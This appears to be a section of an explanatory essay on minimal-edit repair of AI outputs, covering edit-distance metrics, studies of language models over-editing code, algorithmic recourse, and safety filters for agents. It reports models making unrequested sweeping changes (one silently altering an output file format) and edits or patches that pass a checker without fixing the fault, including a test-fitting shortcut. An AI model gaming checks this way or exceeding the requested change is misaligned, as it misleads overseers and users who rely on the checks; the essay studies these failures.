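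The standard measure of edit size for text is Levenshtein distance, which can count edits in characters, words or tokens. Ji and colleagues used it to measure how much Aligner edits. A correct answer about paracetamol might include the sentence "It is safe to take eight tablets in a day." Counted in words, inserting "not" before "safe" is a single edit, but it reverses the meaning. Changing the sentence to "You can have 4 g every 24 hours without harm" takes ten edits because the two share no words, but a reader with 500 mg tablets would take the same dose.

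A distance in meaning should rank these two the other way round. One way to build such a distance is to have a model turn each text into a vector and compare the vectors. Another is to break both texts into separate facts and compute two shares:

kept = facts of x that x′ still implies ÷ all facts of x,

grounded = facts of x′ that x already implied ÷ all facts of x′.

The paraphrase scores 1 on both, while the sentence with "not" scores 0 on both. (Neither kind of distance takes account of how likely the model was to write either text, which calls for a distance between distributions.)

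*From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) used the fact-based approach on doctors' replies that four language models had edited to sound more empathetic. The originals contained 934 facts, and the edited versions contained between 1,194 and 1,429. The best editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept 92% of the original facts, and 91% of the facts in its versions were grounded in the originals. Gemini 2.5 Flash also extracted and compared the facts, so it was evaluating its own edits. Still, all four models added medical content when asked to change only the tone.

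Automatic scores for meaning can also miss large errors that a simple count of edits catches. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) examined corrected machine translations in which the edits outnumbered the words. Almost all of them contained fluent phrases unrelated to the source sentence, often taken from elsewhere in the document. They still scored about 0.78 on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, compared with 0.93 for a heavily edited sentence that kept its meaning.

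A compromise is to count edits but weight them by content. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to correcting a fact than to polishing a phrase. In logs of people editing AI suggestions, its measure had a rank correlation of 0.786 with editing time, compared with 0.684 for Levenshtein distance. It is therefore a better estimate of human effort, but it could be a poor choice for d in the repair formula. If changing a dose counts as a larger edit than changing the words around it, the smallest edit that passes a weak checker may reword the sentence and leave the dose unchanged.

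### Support and preservation

Researchers who revise text for accuracy often report two scores, because any single score can mislead. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) established this practice with a system built on PaLM, a Google model now long out of date. The system writes search questions about a passage, retrieves evidence from the web, and edits the passage only where the evidence contradicts it.

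Their first score, attribution, is the share of sentences that human annotators judge the evidence to support fully. Gao and colleagues point out that an editor could score 100% by throwing the passage away and pasting in a retrieved document, which of course supports itself. The second score therefore measures preservation:

Pres(x, y) = intent(x, y) × max(1 − Lev(x, y)/length(x), 0).

Here Lev counts character edits, and intent is 1 if the revision completely preserves the purpose of the original and 0 otherwise. The harmonic mean of attribution and preservation gives an overall score that is low whenever either is low. These were the results, in per cent, on PaLM's answers to factual questions:

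| Editor | Attribution, before and after | Intent preserved | Preservation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3 | 16.0 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| LaMDA | 18.3 → 30.4 | 26.0 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| RARR | 35.4 → 43.4 | 90.0 | 83.1 | 57.0 |

EFEC, an earlier editor, has the highest attribution, partly because it often cuts a passage down to one sentence, which is easier to support than three. RARR prompts its model to make small changes and also discards any edit of more than 50 characters or half the length of the passage.

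Gao and colleagues then edited 30 passages by hand until the evidence supported everything in them. These hand edits had a preservation score of 88%, so RARR's edits were about the right size, but they left more than half of the sentences without full support. In one case, RARR corrected the number of fingers Homer Simpson has from five to four but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five. Keeping that conclusion counts in RARR's favor when preservation is scored, even though it contradicts the correction.

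*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of evidence-based text generation, traces the use of preservation as an evaluation standard to RARR. *Atomic Fact Decomposition Helps Attributed Question Answering* (2024) reused the character formula and split attribution into recall and precision. The method in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares how much of an answer a repair keeps with how much it reduces the unsupported content that other models find. Simply deleting claims removed more of that content, while more elaborate repairs kept more of the text.

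The same method edited 83.5% of the answers that the benchmark's annotators had marked as clean. That figure may overstate the problem, since each of the judging models had found fault with at least 74% of those answers before any repair. But editors change sound text often enough that researchers now test for it separately. *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 true claims that should be left unchanged. *CLFEC* (2026) counts edits per 100 characters in Chinese professional writing. Paragraphs with both factual and linguistic errors needed 0.72 edits per 100 characters. On paragraphs with no errors, DeepSeek-V3.2 made 1.154 edits per 100 characters in one set-up and 0.391 in the most restrained one.

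### Programs with a known smallest fix

For most texts, nobody knows the smallest edit that would have fixed them. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, avoided this problem by introducing the faults themselves. They took 400 short Python functions with working reference solutions, made one or two small changes to each, such as replacing < with <= or starting a list one place too late, and kept only the versions that failed the original tests. Undoing these changes is a known minimal fix, and for half of the programs that fix is a single token.

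Let b be the broken program, g the known fix and m the model's repair. With d as token Levenshtein distance divided by the length of the longer program, the excess edit distance is

E(m) = d(m, b) − d(g, b).

Zhu and colleagues computed this score only for repairs that passed the tests, so a model could not do well by changing nothing. The average over 50 combinations of model and settings was 0.195. For a typical function of about 100 tokens, that is roughly 20 tokens of unnecessary change.

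In an extreme case, a function needed one corrected line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input validation, type conversion and handling of missing values. Its version and the one-line fix pass the same five tests. Such large edits are avoidable, since Claude Opus 4.7 had a pass rate of 91.8% with an excess of only 0.070, compared with 82.3% and 0.299 for GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort.

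The researchers then added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request. The average excess fell to 0.131, and the excess fell in all 50 settings. The pass rate rose from 81.5% to 83.7%, so changing less did not make the repairs less accurate on these tasks. In a smaller test with Qwen3-14B, a limit of three edited lines cut the excess from 0.123 to 0.024 and left the pass rate almost unchanged.

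A low excess matters little unless programmers care about it. Three developers with five to ten years of experience compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models had written them. Leaving out ties, the majority found the repair with the lower excess easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. The sample of developers was small and they were acquaintances of the researchers, but such high agreement with the metric is unlikely to be due to chance.

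Some large repairs could be valid alternatives to the planted fix. A separate audit of 100 passing repairs with a high excess found unnecessary edits in 79, valid alternatives in 17, and four unclear cases. The measure therefore overstates over-editing somewhat, but most of the over-editing it detects is real.

To see what the needless changes were, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. A repair could have several labels:

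| Kind of change | Share of repairs |
|---|---|
| Adds broad validation, checks or fallbacks | 64.2% |
| Solves the task again instead of patching it | 63.2% |
| Changes outputs or side effects | 34.7% |
| Adds features, such as more elaborate plots | 23.6% |
| Adds backup resources or hardcoded data | 3.2% |

The third row matters most for oversight. One program was supposed to record processor measurements one per line, but GPT-5.5's repaired version wrote them as a single array. The tests passed, but any other program that reads the file line by line would probably break. Five models that repeated the exercise agreed least on this label, so its share is less certain than the others.

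### Why bigger models and longer reasoning don't fix it

Over-editing did not fall steadily with model size in the one family Zhu and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-Coder, which ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models repaired more programs, but the excess in their successful repairs rose from 0.108 to 0.127 between the 14-billion and 32-billion versions. Reasoning before answering slightly reduced the excess for most of the models compared, but it made GPT-5.5's repairs considerably more complex. With the instruction to preserve the original, reasoning led Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to make smaller edits and DeepSeek V3.2 to make larger ones.

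Zhu and colleagues suggest that models over-edit because they behave as if the task were to deliver robust code. A more capable model can do that more thoroughly, and a model with more time to think can find more potential problems to fix. List-slicing bugs fit this account. Among the bugs most associated with over-editing, models repaired these most reliably but also with the largest excess (0.353), perhaps because an off-by-one index looks like a sign of deeper problems. A misunderstanding of the task would also explain why one clause in the prompt helps and why greater capability doesn't reliably help.

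Training can make the preference more durable. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter model, with a reward of 0.1 minus the excess for a passing repair and −0.2 for a failed one. On kinds of bug it had not seen in training, the model passed 78.2% of the time with an excess of 0.050. When trained instead to imitate minimal fixes, it passed 93.2% of the time on familiar kinds of bug but only 45.8% on new ones. Under the reinforcement learning reward, a correct repair with an excess above 0.3 scores lower than a broken one. An overseer could accept that only if something else reliably caught the broken repairs.

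Another option is to let the model rewrite freely and then undo the unnecessary edits. *Rewrite, Then Veto* (2026) does this for errors in scanned text. Reverting every edit that did not touch a real error gave better results than keeping the full rewrite. However, the experiment relied on knowing where the errors were, and an overseer usually doesn't know that.

### Small edits that do harm

The planted bugs are also a reason to question whether small edits are valuable at all. If changing one token repairs half of these programs, then changing one token was enough to break them. Levenshtein distance is the same in both directions, so an edit with a small d could be either a repair or a new fault.

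*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system in which a verifier checks each claim in an answer and a rewriter corrects the ones the verifier refutes. The system cut false content by roughly a factor of ten. But an audit of 160 cases found 15 in which the verifier refuted a correct claim and the rewriter turned it into an error. Limiting edits to the flagged claims did not prevent these errors because the flags were wrong.

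A small edit gives a reviewer less to check, but its size is no evidence that it is right. A reviewer can work out whether one changed line is correct, whereas a change in the file format could go unnoticed among 60 new lines. The reviewer can also keep whatever confidence they already had in the rest of the program, because that code hasn't changed.

This benefit depends on someone reviewing the change and on the original being worth keeping. Gao and colleagues concede that their scores heavily penalise the large revision that a thoroughly misguided passage needs. A short list of changes can also direct attention to the wrong place. A reviewer who sees only that "8 g" has become "4 g" will probably approve the change and miss the sixteen tablets, which aren't on the list because nobody edited them.

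## When no acceptable version is close

The repair formula returns the nearest passing output, however far away it is. The paracetamol answer is easy to correct because an acceptable version is only two words away. An output is harder to correct when the editor has no right to change the parts that need changing, or when each correction makes something else false. If the model did the wrong task, nothing close to its output is worth having.

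Research on recourse has had to deal with similar problems.

### What an editor has to leave alone

In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) imagine a lender that knows two things about each applicant: whether they have applied before and whether they are at least 60. Either answer can change from no to yes but never back. The lender's most accurate model approves everyone except the 42 people for whom both answers are yes, although 15 of them would repay. The nearest approved applicant differs from them in only one answer, but they can't become younger or undo an earlier application. Kothari and colleagues call this a fixed prediction, because nothing the person does will reverse it. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe a real case in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, where a British model for allocating donor livers excluded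 all young patients, however ill they were.

The actions open to a person, A(x), determine a reachable set:

R(x) = {x + a : a in A(x)}.

Recourse exists only if the model approves at least one case in R(x). The constraints on A(x) can be simple, such as that age can only increase, or they can link several features, such as that someone without a job must work zero hours a week.

An overseer who draws up the action set for an output can easily allow too much. Suppose the checker multiplies the number of tablets by the milligrams in each. An editor could satisfy it by changing "8 g" to "4 g" and "500 mg" to "250 mg", since sixteen 250 mg tablets contain 4 g. This takes two edits, as many as the correct repair, and makes the text consistent. But the user's tablets still contain 500 mg each, and sixteen of them are an overdose. Editing the text doesn't change the strength of the tablets, so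 the editor has to treat it as fixed, just as a lender has to treat an applicant's birthplace as fixed.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) adds a category between things a person can change directly and things nobody can change. It covers things a person can change only indirectly, such as a credit score. An invoice total is similar. An editor shouldn't overwrite it directly, but it has to change whenever an item on the invoice does.

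### Staying near real cases

In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) object that the nearest approved case may resemble no real person, even if the change needed to reach it is permitted. They also object to advice that skips necessary steps, such as telling low-skilled mortgage applicants to double their salaries without first improving their skills.

Their method, FACE, builds a graph in which each point is a real case from the data. It joins points that are close together, and in the experiments it gives each step the length

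w = −log p(midpoint) × ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖,

where p estimates how densely the data fill the space halfway between the two cases. A step through an empty region therefore counts as long. FACE discards destinations where data are sparse or the model is unsure, then finds the shortest route to one that remains. If the settings are too strict, it returns nothing. Poyiadzi and colleagues loosened the settings in stages, and the result went from no recommendation to a good one and then to a bad one. An overseer who keeps relaxing the limits on a repair until something passes can expect much the same.

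For text, the obvious counterpart of density is the likelihood a language model assigns to a passage. A very unnatural repair is poor style, and a checker's approval of it is also weak evidence that it is acceptable. Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that classifiers tend to be less reliable where they have seen little data, especially near a decision boundary. High likelihood is weak evidence too, because an error such as "sixteen tablets" can be fluent.

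The route matters less for text than for people, because nobody has to live through a half-edited paragraph. It does matter when an agent works on a live system, because the system actually passes through every intermediate state. For example, two bank transfers may leave both accounts in credit at the end, but overdraw one of them along the way if the agent makes the transfers in the wrong order.

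Being realistic and being possible are separate requirements. The survey by Karimi and colleagues gives the example of a Middle Eastern PhD student who is denied a US visa. Many successful applicants may differ from the student only in birthplace. They are realistic cases, but the student cannot become one of them because a birthplace can't be changed.

### The cheapest change on paper

Features also affect one another, so the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest to make. In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a bank approves a loan if salary plus five times the account balance reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000, has $25,000 in the bank, and saves 30% of any raise.

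| Plan | Salary | Balance | Salary + 5 × balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Raise salary, ignoring savings | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| Raise balance only | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| Raise salary and save as usual | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

A method that treats the two features as independent recommends adding $5,000 to the balance. But a $10,000 raise also brings $3,000 in savings. By the paper's measure, the raise takes about half the effort, even though it leaves the applicant further from where they started.

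Side effects can also make a plan fail. A farming team might move its rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield at that altitude, but the air there is cooler, so the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that making only the changes listed in the nearest counterfactual guarantees approval in general if and only if no other feature depends on the ones changed. When those changes do work, the lowest-effort plan that accounts for side effects never takes more effort than they do. In a test on German credit data, a 32-year-old man would have to wait six years under the older approach. Under theirs, he would wait one year and borrow $800 less, which took 42% less effort by their measure. The exact reduction depends on how that measure weighs a year of waiting against a smaller loan.

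The rule for updating a dependent feature is short. Its new value is the old value plus the difference between what its causes now imply and what they implied before. If the number of tablets is the dose in grams divided by 0.5, then lowering the dose from 8 g to 4 g gives

new tablets = 16 + (8 − 16) = 8.

In the savings example, the update follows from the applicant's habits, but in a text the editor has to make it. The true minimal repair therefore includes every statement that depends on the dose, such as any line saying that a packet of sixteen will last a day. A wrong revenue figure on the first page of a report might affect twenty percentages later, and correcting only the first page would leave the report inconsistent.

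A spreadsheet is an exception, since its formulas record the dependencies. An editor can still break them by typing a number over a formula. The cell may be correct today, but it won't update when someone changes the figures that should determine it. Karimi and colleagues would call this a structural intervention, which cuts a variable off from its causes. They contrast it with an additive intervention, which leaves those causes in effect, like borrowing money from family while continuing to save.

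Most texts have no formulas showing which parts depend on which. An editor can work out that the number of tablets depends on the number of grams, but it is much harder to list everything in an essay that depends on its second paragraph.

### Assumptions that are easy to miss

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions behind advice of the form "change this and you will get the loan". Each assumption has a counterpart in minimal-edit repair.

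| Assumption | How it can fail for a borrower | How it can fail for an output |
|---|---|---|
| A change in a feature corresponds to a clear action | A better-paid job raises income but resets length of employment | "Lower the dose" leaves open what to do about the tablets |
| The training data show which changes are comparable | One lender equates a year in a job with $5,000 of income, another with $10,000 | A word count treats a changed dose and a changed adjective as equal |
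| Only this decision matters | Staying in a job to please the bank means forgoing better health insurance elsewhere | A fix that satisfies a security check breaks another program |
| The model is stable, consistently rewards change in one direction, and only says yes or no | A model favors two to four years in a job over five | Lowering a dose makes an answer safer, until the medicine no longer works |

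Barocas and colleagues also describe how advice can fail because it leaves something out. A bank tells a woman to raise her income and reduce her debt, but not that she should stay in her job. She moves to a better-paid job, and the bank refuses her again because she has only just started it. An editing model given only a list of faults can fail in the same way, so it may also need a list of what to keep.

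### Wrong figures, misleading arguments and wrong tasks

How far these problems spread depends on the fault. A wrong figure is a local fault. Claims that depend on it may be scattered through the text, but an editor can find and correct them, and the rest of the answer is still useful.

The fault in a misleading argument is spread throughout the text. Suppose an answer spends three paragraphs suggesting that the 4 g limit is overcautious, using real studies and accurate quotations, and no single sentence is false. If an editor deletes the conclusion, readers can still draw it from the rest. Adding a warning doesn't solve the problem either, because the answer still argues against it. The editor would have to change the evidence and emphasis in each paragraph, which amounts to writing a new answer.

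If a parent asks for a toddler's dose and the model gives the adult dose, the model has done the wrong task. Every sentence in the answer might be true, but almost none of it helps the parent, and a repair that keeps most of the original words is dangerous.

Formal language theory has an exact version of the difference between local and spread faults. Benedikt, Puppis and Riveros (2013), in *Bounded Repairability of Word Languages*, take two sets of strings, R for what may come in and T for what is valid. With dist as Levenshtein distance, they define

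cost(R, T) = sup over u in R of min over v in T of dist(u, v).

The worst-case number of edits needed to turn a string in R into one in T may be infinite, because the strings can be arbitrarily long. If strings in R consist of any number of a's followed by any number of b's, and T requires a single c between them, one insertion always suffices. If strings in R consist of any number of a's and T allows only b's, a string of a thousand a's needs a thousand edits.

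Benedikt and colleagues assume that a finite automaton recognises each language. An automaton reads a string letter by letter and has a fixed number of states, so a long string must take it through loops of repeated states. The number of edits stays bounded exactly when, for every sequence of these loops in R's automaton, T's automaton has a sequence of loops, in the right order, that accepts the same material. The editor can then leave the long looping passages alone and rewrite only the joins between them. The number of joins is limited, and each needs no more new letters than T's automaton has states. If some loop has no match, a string can repeat it any number of times, and the number of edits grows without limit.

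A wrong figure can be corrected once, like a faulty join in an automaton, but a misleading argument has to be corrected again in every paragraph, like a faulty loop. This is only an analogy, since nobody has an automaton that recognises honest arguments. It does suggest that if longer outputs of the same kind need proportionally more edits, the fault is spread through the text.

When R contains every possible string, the condition is stricter, and bounded repair is possible only if T's automaton has a loop that accepts anything. "The answer must start with a notice" meets this condition, but "the answer must never contain the letter a" does not. So an editor can guarantee a bounded number of edits on every input only if the requirement leaves most of the text unrestricted.

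### Editing without seeing the end

The number of edits also depends on how far ahead the editor can read. Benedikt and colleagues give an example in which a string starts with a or b, continues with any number of c's, and ends with a run of either a's or b's. The string is valid if the first letter matches the final run. An editor that reads the whole string first needs at most one edit, to the first letter. If the editor can read only k letters ahead, a long enough run of c's forces it to commit to the first letter before it reaches the final run. If the two don't match, it has to change every letter in the final run, however long that run is.

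The same thing can happen to a drug trial summary that opens with a verdict, followed by a long description of the methods and then the results. If the verdict is wrong, an editor with the complete text can change "works" to "does not work". An editor that has already released the opening sentence would have to change every correct result to match it. More lookahead doesn't remove the problem. Benedikt and colleagues prove that if an editor with any fixed amount of lookahead can keep the number of edits bounded, an editor with none can too.

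Stream Aligner has a slight advantage because the main model writes the later sentences to fit each correction. But if the corrector misses a wrong verdict, the results can't fit that verdict unless they are misreported.

### When refusing is the dangerous choice

An agent that acts in the world can't start over, and it may not be able to stop safely either. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* that when a car is heading for an obstacle, a system that refuses to steer can cause the crash. Their guardrail, ReGuard, checks whether the agent will still be able to stay safe after its next action.

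A margin function ℓ(s) measures how far the state of the world s is from failure, and is negative once failure has happened. For a driving agent it could be the distance to the nearest obstacle. For each situation z, as the agent perceives it, the safety value is

V(z) = max over policies π of min over times t of ℓ(sₜ).

V(z) measures how close the agent comes to failure, starting from situation z, if it does everything it can to avoid failing. The safe set contains every situation with V(z) ≥ 0. Outside this set, no sequence of actions prevents failure, so repairing the next action can't be enough.

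Suppose an agent has an $80 shopping cart, a $50 budget that applies at checkout, and time to remove two items. The two most expensive items cost $20 and $12, and removing both brings the total to $48. If the agent removes a $3 pen first, the lowest total it can then reach is $57. Removing the pen takes the agent out of the safe set, even though it looks harmless and lowers the total.

To catch such actions, ReGuard estimates Q(z, a), the safety value if the agent takes action a now. ReGuard allows the action if Q is positive and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest Q. Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard by reinforcement learning on simulated outcomes, starting from a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters.

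In the driving test, a car moves at constant speed past two obstacles, and the controller reads a text description and chooses how to steer. These are the results when each system steered throughout:

| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with exact knowledge of the car's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's judgments of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
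| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard comes close to the controller with exact knowledge. The general-purpose models had no training on the task, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do. ReGuard's weakness is overconfidence, as it recognised only 56% of the actions from which it would go on to fail.

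Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to supervise other driving agents, and compared it with a monitor that simply stops the simulation when it detects danger. That monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because it stopped the simulation before the crash, which a driver on a real road can't do. It brought no more cars to the goal than the unsupervised agents did. Adding a recovery policy to it barely helped, even when the policy was good at driving alone, because the monitor had been trained to detect actions that cause an immediate crash, and by then it was usually too late to steer away.

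The shopping test is much smaller, with only eight starting carts. The agent could remove at most five items before checkout. ReGuard kept seven of the carts within the $50 budget, as did GPT-4o without special training. Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters kept five each, but a difference of two carts is suggestive at best.

ReGuard replaces a rejected action with a recovery action, which it chooses without considering what the rejected action was. If the agent proposes steering 3 degrees to the right and anything from 5 degrees up would be safe, the nearest safe action is 5 degrees, but ReGuard might choose 20 because that leaves more room. Some safety filters in robotics look for the smallest correction instead. Pandya and colleagues call their design "least-restrictive", which refers to how seldom it should intervene, not how little it changes when it does. Prioritizing extra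 room over a small change is probably right for a car about to hit something, but an agent halfway through a delicate negotiation might lose a great deal if its next message bore no relation to the one it had meant to send.

### When to stop repairing

An overseer would like to know that no repair exists before giving up. Kothari and colleagues distinguish between a search that finds an action that works, one that proves none does, and one that ends without an answer. Many recourse methods confuse the last two because they don't try every action. If an agent has three steering commands, the overseer can test each one and learn whether any works. Free text has far too many possible edits to test them all, so the search will usually end without an answer, and the overseer needs a rule for when to stop.

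Successful repairs of past outputs don't guarantee that future outputs will have an acceptable version nearby. Lawless and colleagues show that checking individual cases can miss whole regions in which nobody has recourse. Their method finds such regions for linear classifiers, but checkers of text are rarely that simple.

Under one workable rule, the editor first lists what has to stay fixed, then makes the smallest correction, traces its consequences through the output, and checks the whole output again. The editor should stop if the next correction would change something on the list, if each round of corrections creates as many problems as it solves, or if the surviving text no longer answers the question. The limit on rounds should also be set in advance, because FACE arrived at its bad recommendations by relaxing that limit after each failure.

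The overseer can block the output if the user or agent can safely go without one. If delay or silence is dangerous, the overseer needs a replacement prepared early enough to work, such as a recovery manoeuvre for the car or the number of a poisons helpline for the parent. Resampling makes sense when there is time, the model usually does the task well, and the checker can detect the fault if it recurs. If the model did the wrong task, the overseer should first find out why it misunderstood. If the parent's question never mentioned the child's age, another ten answers to the same question may all be about adults.

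## Edits that pass the check without fixing the fault

Suppose the checker in the paracetamol example is a rule that looks for numerals followed by "g" and rejects any daily dose above 4 g. Changing "8 g" to "eight g" gets the answer past the rule, which no longer finds a numeral, but a reader who follows the answer still takes an overdose. This edit changes only one word, whereas the full repair changes two because it lowers both the dose and the number of tablets.

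The main objection to minimal-edit repair is that it will tend to find edits like "eight g", which pass the check without fixing the fault. The argument is that repair searches for the smallest change that passes the checker, but the checker is imperfect and passes some unacceptable outputs. For some faults, hiding the fault takes a smaller edit than fixing it, so the search returns the edit that hides it. The argument doesn't assume that the editor intends to deceive anyone.

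The repair formula implies that the editor searches for an edit that passes, but real editors do this to different degrees. A fixed rule that replaces "8 g" with "4 g" doesn't search, and a language model that corrects the dose once, on request, barely searches. A loop that edits, runs the checker and edits again until something passes does search, even if each edit is an honest attempt to fix the fault.

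Whether disguising a fault takes fewer edits than removing it depends on the fault and on how the edit distance d is measured. If the fault is one insulting word, deleting the word takes no more edits than misspelling it. If the fault is a misleading argument three paragraphs long, removing it may take hundreds of edits, while a ten-word disclaimer might be enough to get the text past a classifier. Weighting edits by content makes this problem worse. So does measuring distance in meaning, because a disguise such as "eight g" then counts as no change at all.

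### Accepted but not improved

The same problem arises in algorithmic recourse, where the edits are to a person's circumstances instead of a text. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine an insurer whose model predicts the risk of insuring a car. Defensive drivers tend to own minivans, so the model learns to treat a minivan as a sign of low risk. An applicant can therefore get a better prediction by switching to a minivan, without driving any more safely. Once enough applicants have done this, owning a minivan no longer indicates careful driving, and a refitted model will stop predicting lower risk for minivan owners.

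König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, where the model's prediction becomes favourable, from improvement, where the actual outcome the model predicts does. Gaming is acceptance without improvement. If a hospital uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid, a visitor with a cough can take cough drops and be accepted while remaining just as infectious, whereas vaccination lowers the risk of infection itself.

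They then measured how often standard recourse methods recommend gaming. They simulated four populations, which let them know the true effect of every action, and compared three ways of choosing a recommendation. One is the nearest counterfactual of Wachter and colleagues. Another is the causal version by Karimi and colleagues, which allows for side effects but still aims at acceptance. Their own method looks for the cheapest action that gives at least a chosen probability of improvement. The table compares the nearest counterfactual with their method at a target of 95%, averaged over ten runs with 200 people each:

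| Simulated setting | Nearest counterfactual: accepted / improved / cost | Aimed at improvement: accepted / improved / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring programmers | 100% / 0% / 1.34 | 98% / 98% / 11.23 |
| Covid screening | 100% / 0% / 0.60 | 95% / 95% / 1.97 |
| Abstract, one feature open to gaming | 98% / 17% / 2.28 | 98% / 96% / 3.32 |
| Abstract, no feature open to gaming | 100% / 41% / 3.08 | 100% / 95% / 4.08 |

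The causal version did little better than the nearest counterfactual. Its improvement rate was about zero in the first two settings and at most 25% in the third. In the hiring example, both methods recommended that applicants polish their profiles on the code-sharing site GitHub, for instance by adding more commits (saved changes to a project), while the improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience.

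The researchers set the costs themselves, and in the hiring example one step up in education costs as much as 50,000 extra commits, so the zero is unsurprising. It does confirm that nothing in these methods stops them from gaming the check when that costs less than real improvement. But gaming the check doesn't always cost less. In the third setting, aiming for a 75% chance of improvement produced improvement in 77% of cases at an average cost of 2.16, slightly less than that of the nearest counterfactual.

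In the fourth setting, every feature is a real cause of the outcome, so gaming is impossible. Even so, only 41% of the people who followed the nearest counterfactual improved, because the method leaves almost no margin. It stops as soon as the predicted chance of a good outcome passes 50%, so we should expect about half of the accepted cases to turn out badly.

The comparison with text is imperfect because changing the form can't change whether a visitor has Covid, whereas the fault in a text is in the text itself, where an editor can always reach it. In both cases, though, a checker responds to signs of a fault, and changing those signs may be easier than fixing the fault.

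### Patches that satisfy the tests

Program repair researchers have had terms for this distinction for years. *ComPass* (2026) calls a patch plausible if it passes the existing tests, correct if it also does what the developer's intended fix would do, and overfitting if it is plausible but not correct. In 2015, Qi and colleagues found that most of the plausible patches from the automatic tools of the time were incorrect.

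Language models write better patches than those tools, but *PAFT* (2026) notes that most repair methods built on them still aim only to pass the available tests. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026), a survey, lists patches that suppress a symptom without meeting the specification as one of the persistent risks. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) classified the mistakes that language models make when repairing programs, and 16.38% of those mistakes were in patches that passed all of the developers' tests. In one of these patches, Claude wrote a shortcut that fitted the particular test cases. Others fixed only some of the places where the bug occurred, like the paracetamol answer with the right grams and the wrong tablets.

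Larger edits can also pass the tests without fixing the fault. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a bug in a program that reads messages from a tracking device. The smallest repair is the correct one here. It adds one check, before the program reads the device's status, that at least two bytes of the message remain. A language model instead added six checks across four read operations. One of the extra checks makes the program skip the time field when the message is too short, without moving past the bytes that are there. The program then reads part of the time as the status and records a wrong position. The tests still pass because none of them covers an incomplete message.

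### The same search as an attack

Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that attackers use essentially the same search to fool image classifiers. They argued that these attacks are not explanations because they use a distance measure that favors tiny changes to many pixels, which is wrong for explanation, and because they produce images that could not occur in reality.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. Some attacks change a single pixel, the sparsest change possible, and others still work after the picture is printed and photographed with a cheap camera. They argue that the two searches are formally equivalent and that the difference lies in what the inputs mean. "Your income was too low" is an explanation because people understand income, but a list of altered pixels is not.

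Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that the two are formally different. A classifier that is always right can still have counterfactuals. For a given image of a 3, the nearest image it classifies as a 9 might be a real 9 that looks rather like the 3. But the classifier has no adversarial examples, because nobody can fool it.

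He defines a counterfactual to x as an input c for which

d(c, x) is minimal, subject to f(c) ≠ f(x).

An adversarial example is an input x′ that meets three conditions:

d(x′, x) < ε, f(x′) ≠ f(x), and f(x′) ≠ the true label of x′.

An adversarial example has to be misclassified, but a counterfactual doesn't. A counterfactual does have to be the closest input to the original that gets a different result, because a more distant one may include changes that had no effect on the decision. An adversarial example only has to be close enough. Freiesleben considers this difference in distance less important than the one in misclassification.

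His loan example shows why the true label matters. A woman could get her loan by earning €5,000 more a year and paying off another loan, or by claiming to have two more pets than she does, which the bank is unlikely to verify. Both changes flip the decision, but the second doesn't make her any better able to repay.

This reply is correct when applied to repair, but it isn't very reassuring. If the checker is always right (C = G), every repair is acceptable. With any other checker, the nearest passing output is always a counterfactual, and it is also an adversarial example if it is close to the original and passes wrongly. Telling good repairs from bad ones requires the true label, which the repair formula doesn't contain.

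How often do the two searches arrive at the same place? Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked this out for models whose score is linear near the input, f(x) = w·x + b. With suitable settings, the method of Wachter and colleagues and two well-known attacks all make the same change,

δ = (s − f(x)) w / ‖w‖²,

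where s is the target score. This is the straight line to the boundary. On data about incomes and bail decisions, explanation methods and attacks of the same family also ranked the features by size of change in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.90 and 1.00. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers who give out such explanations are tricking their own models.

Their results can't settle that, because they compare the two searches with each other and not with the truth. Even if both searches work in the same way, that doesn't show whether either one fixes the fault. The simulations by König and colleagues are better evidence because they record whether the underlying fact changed.

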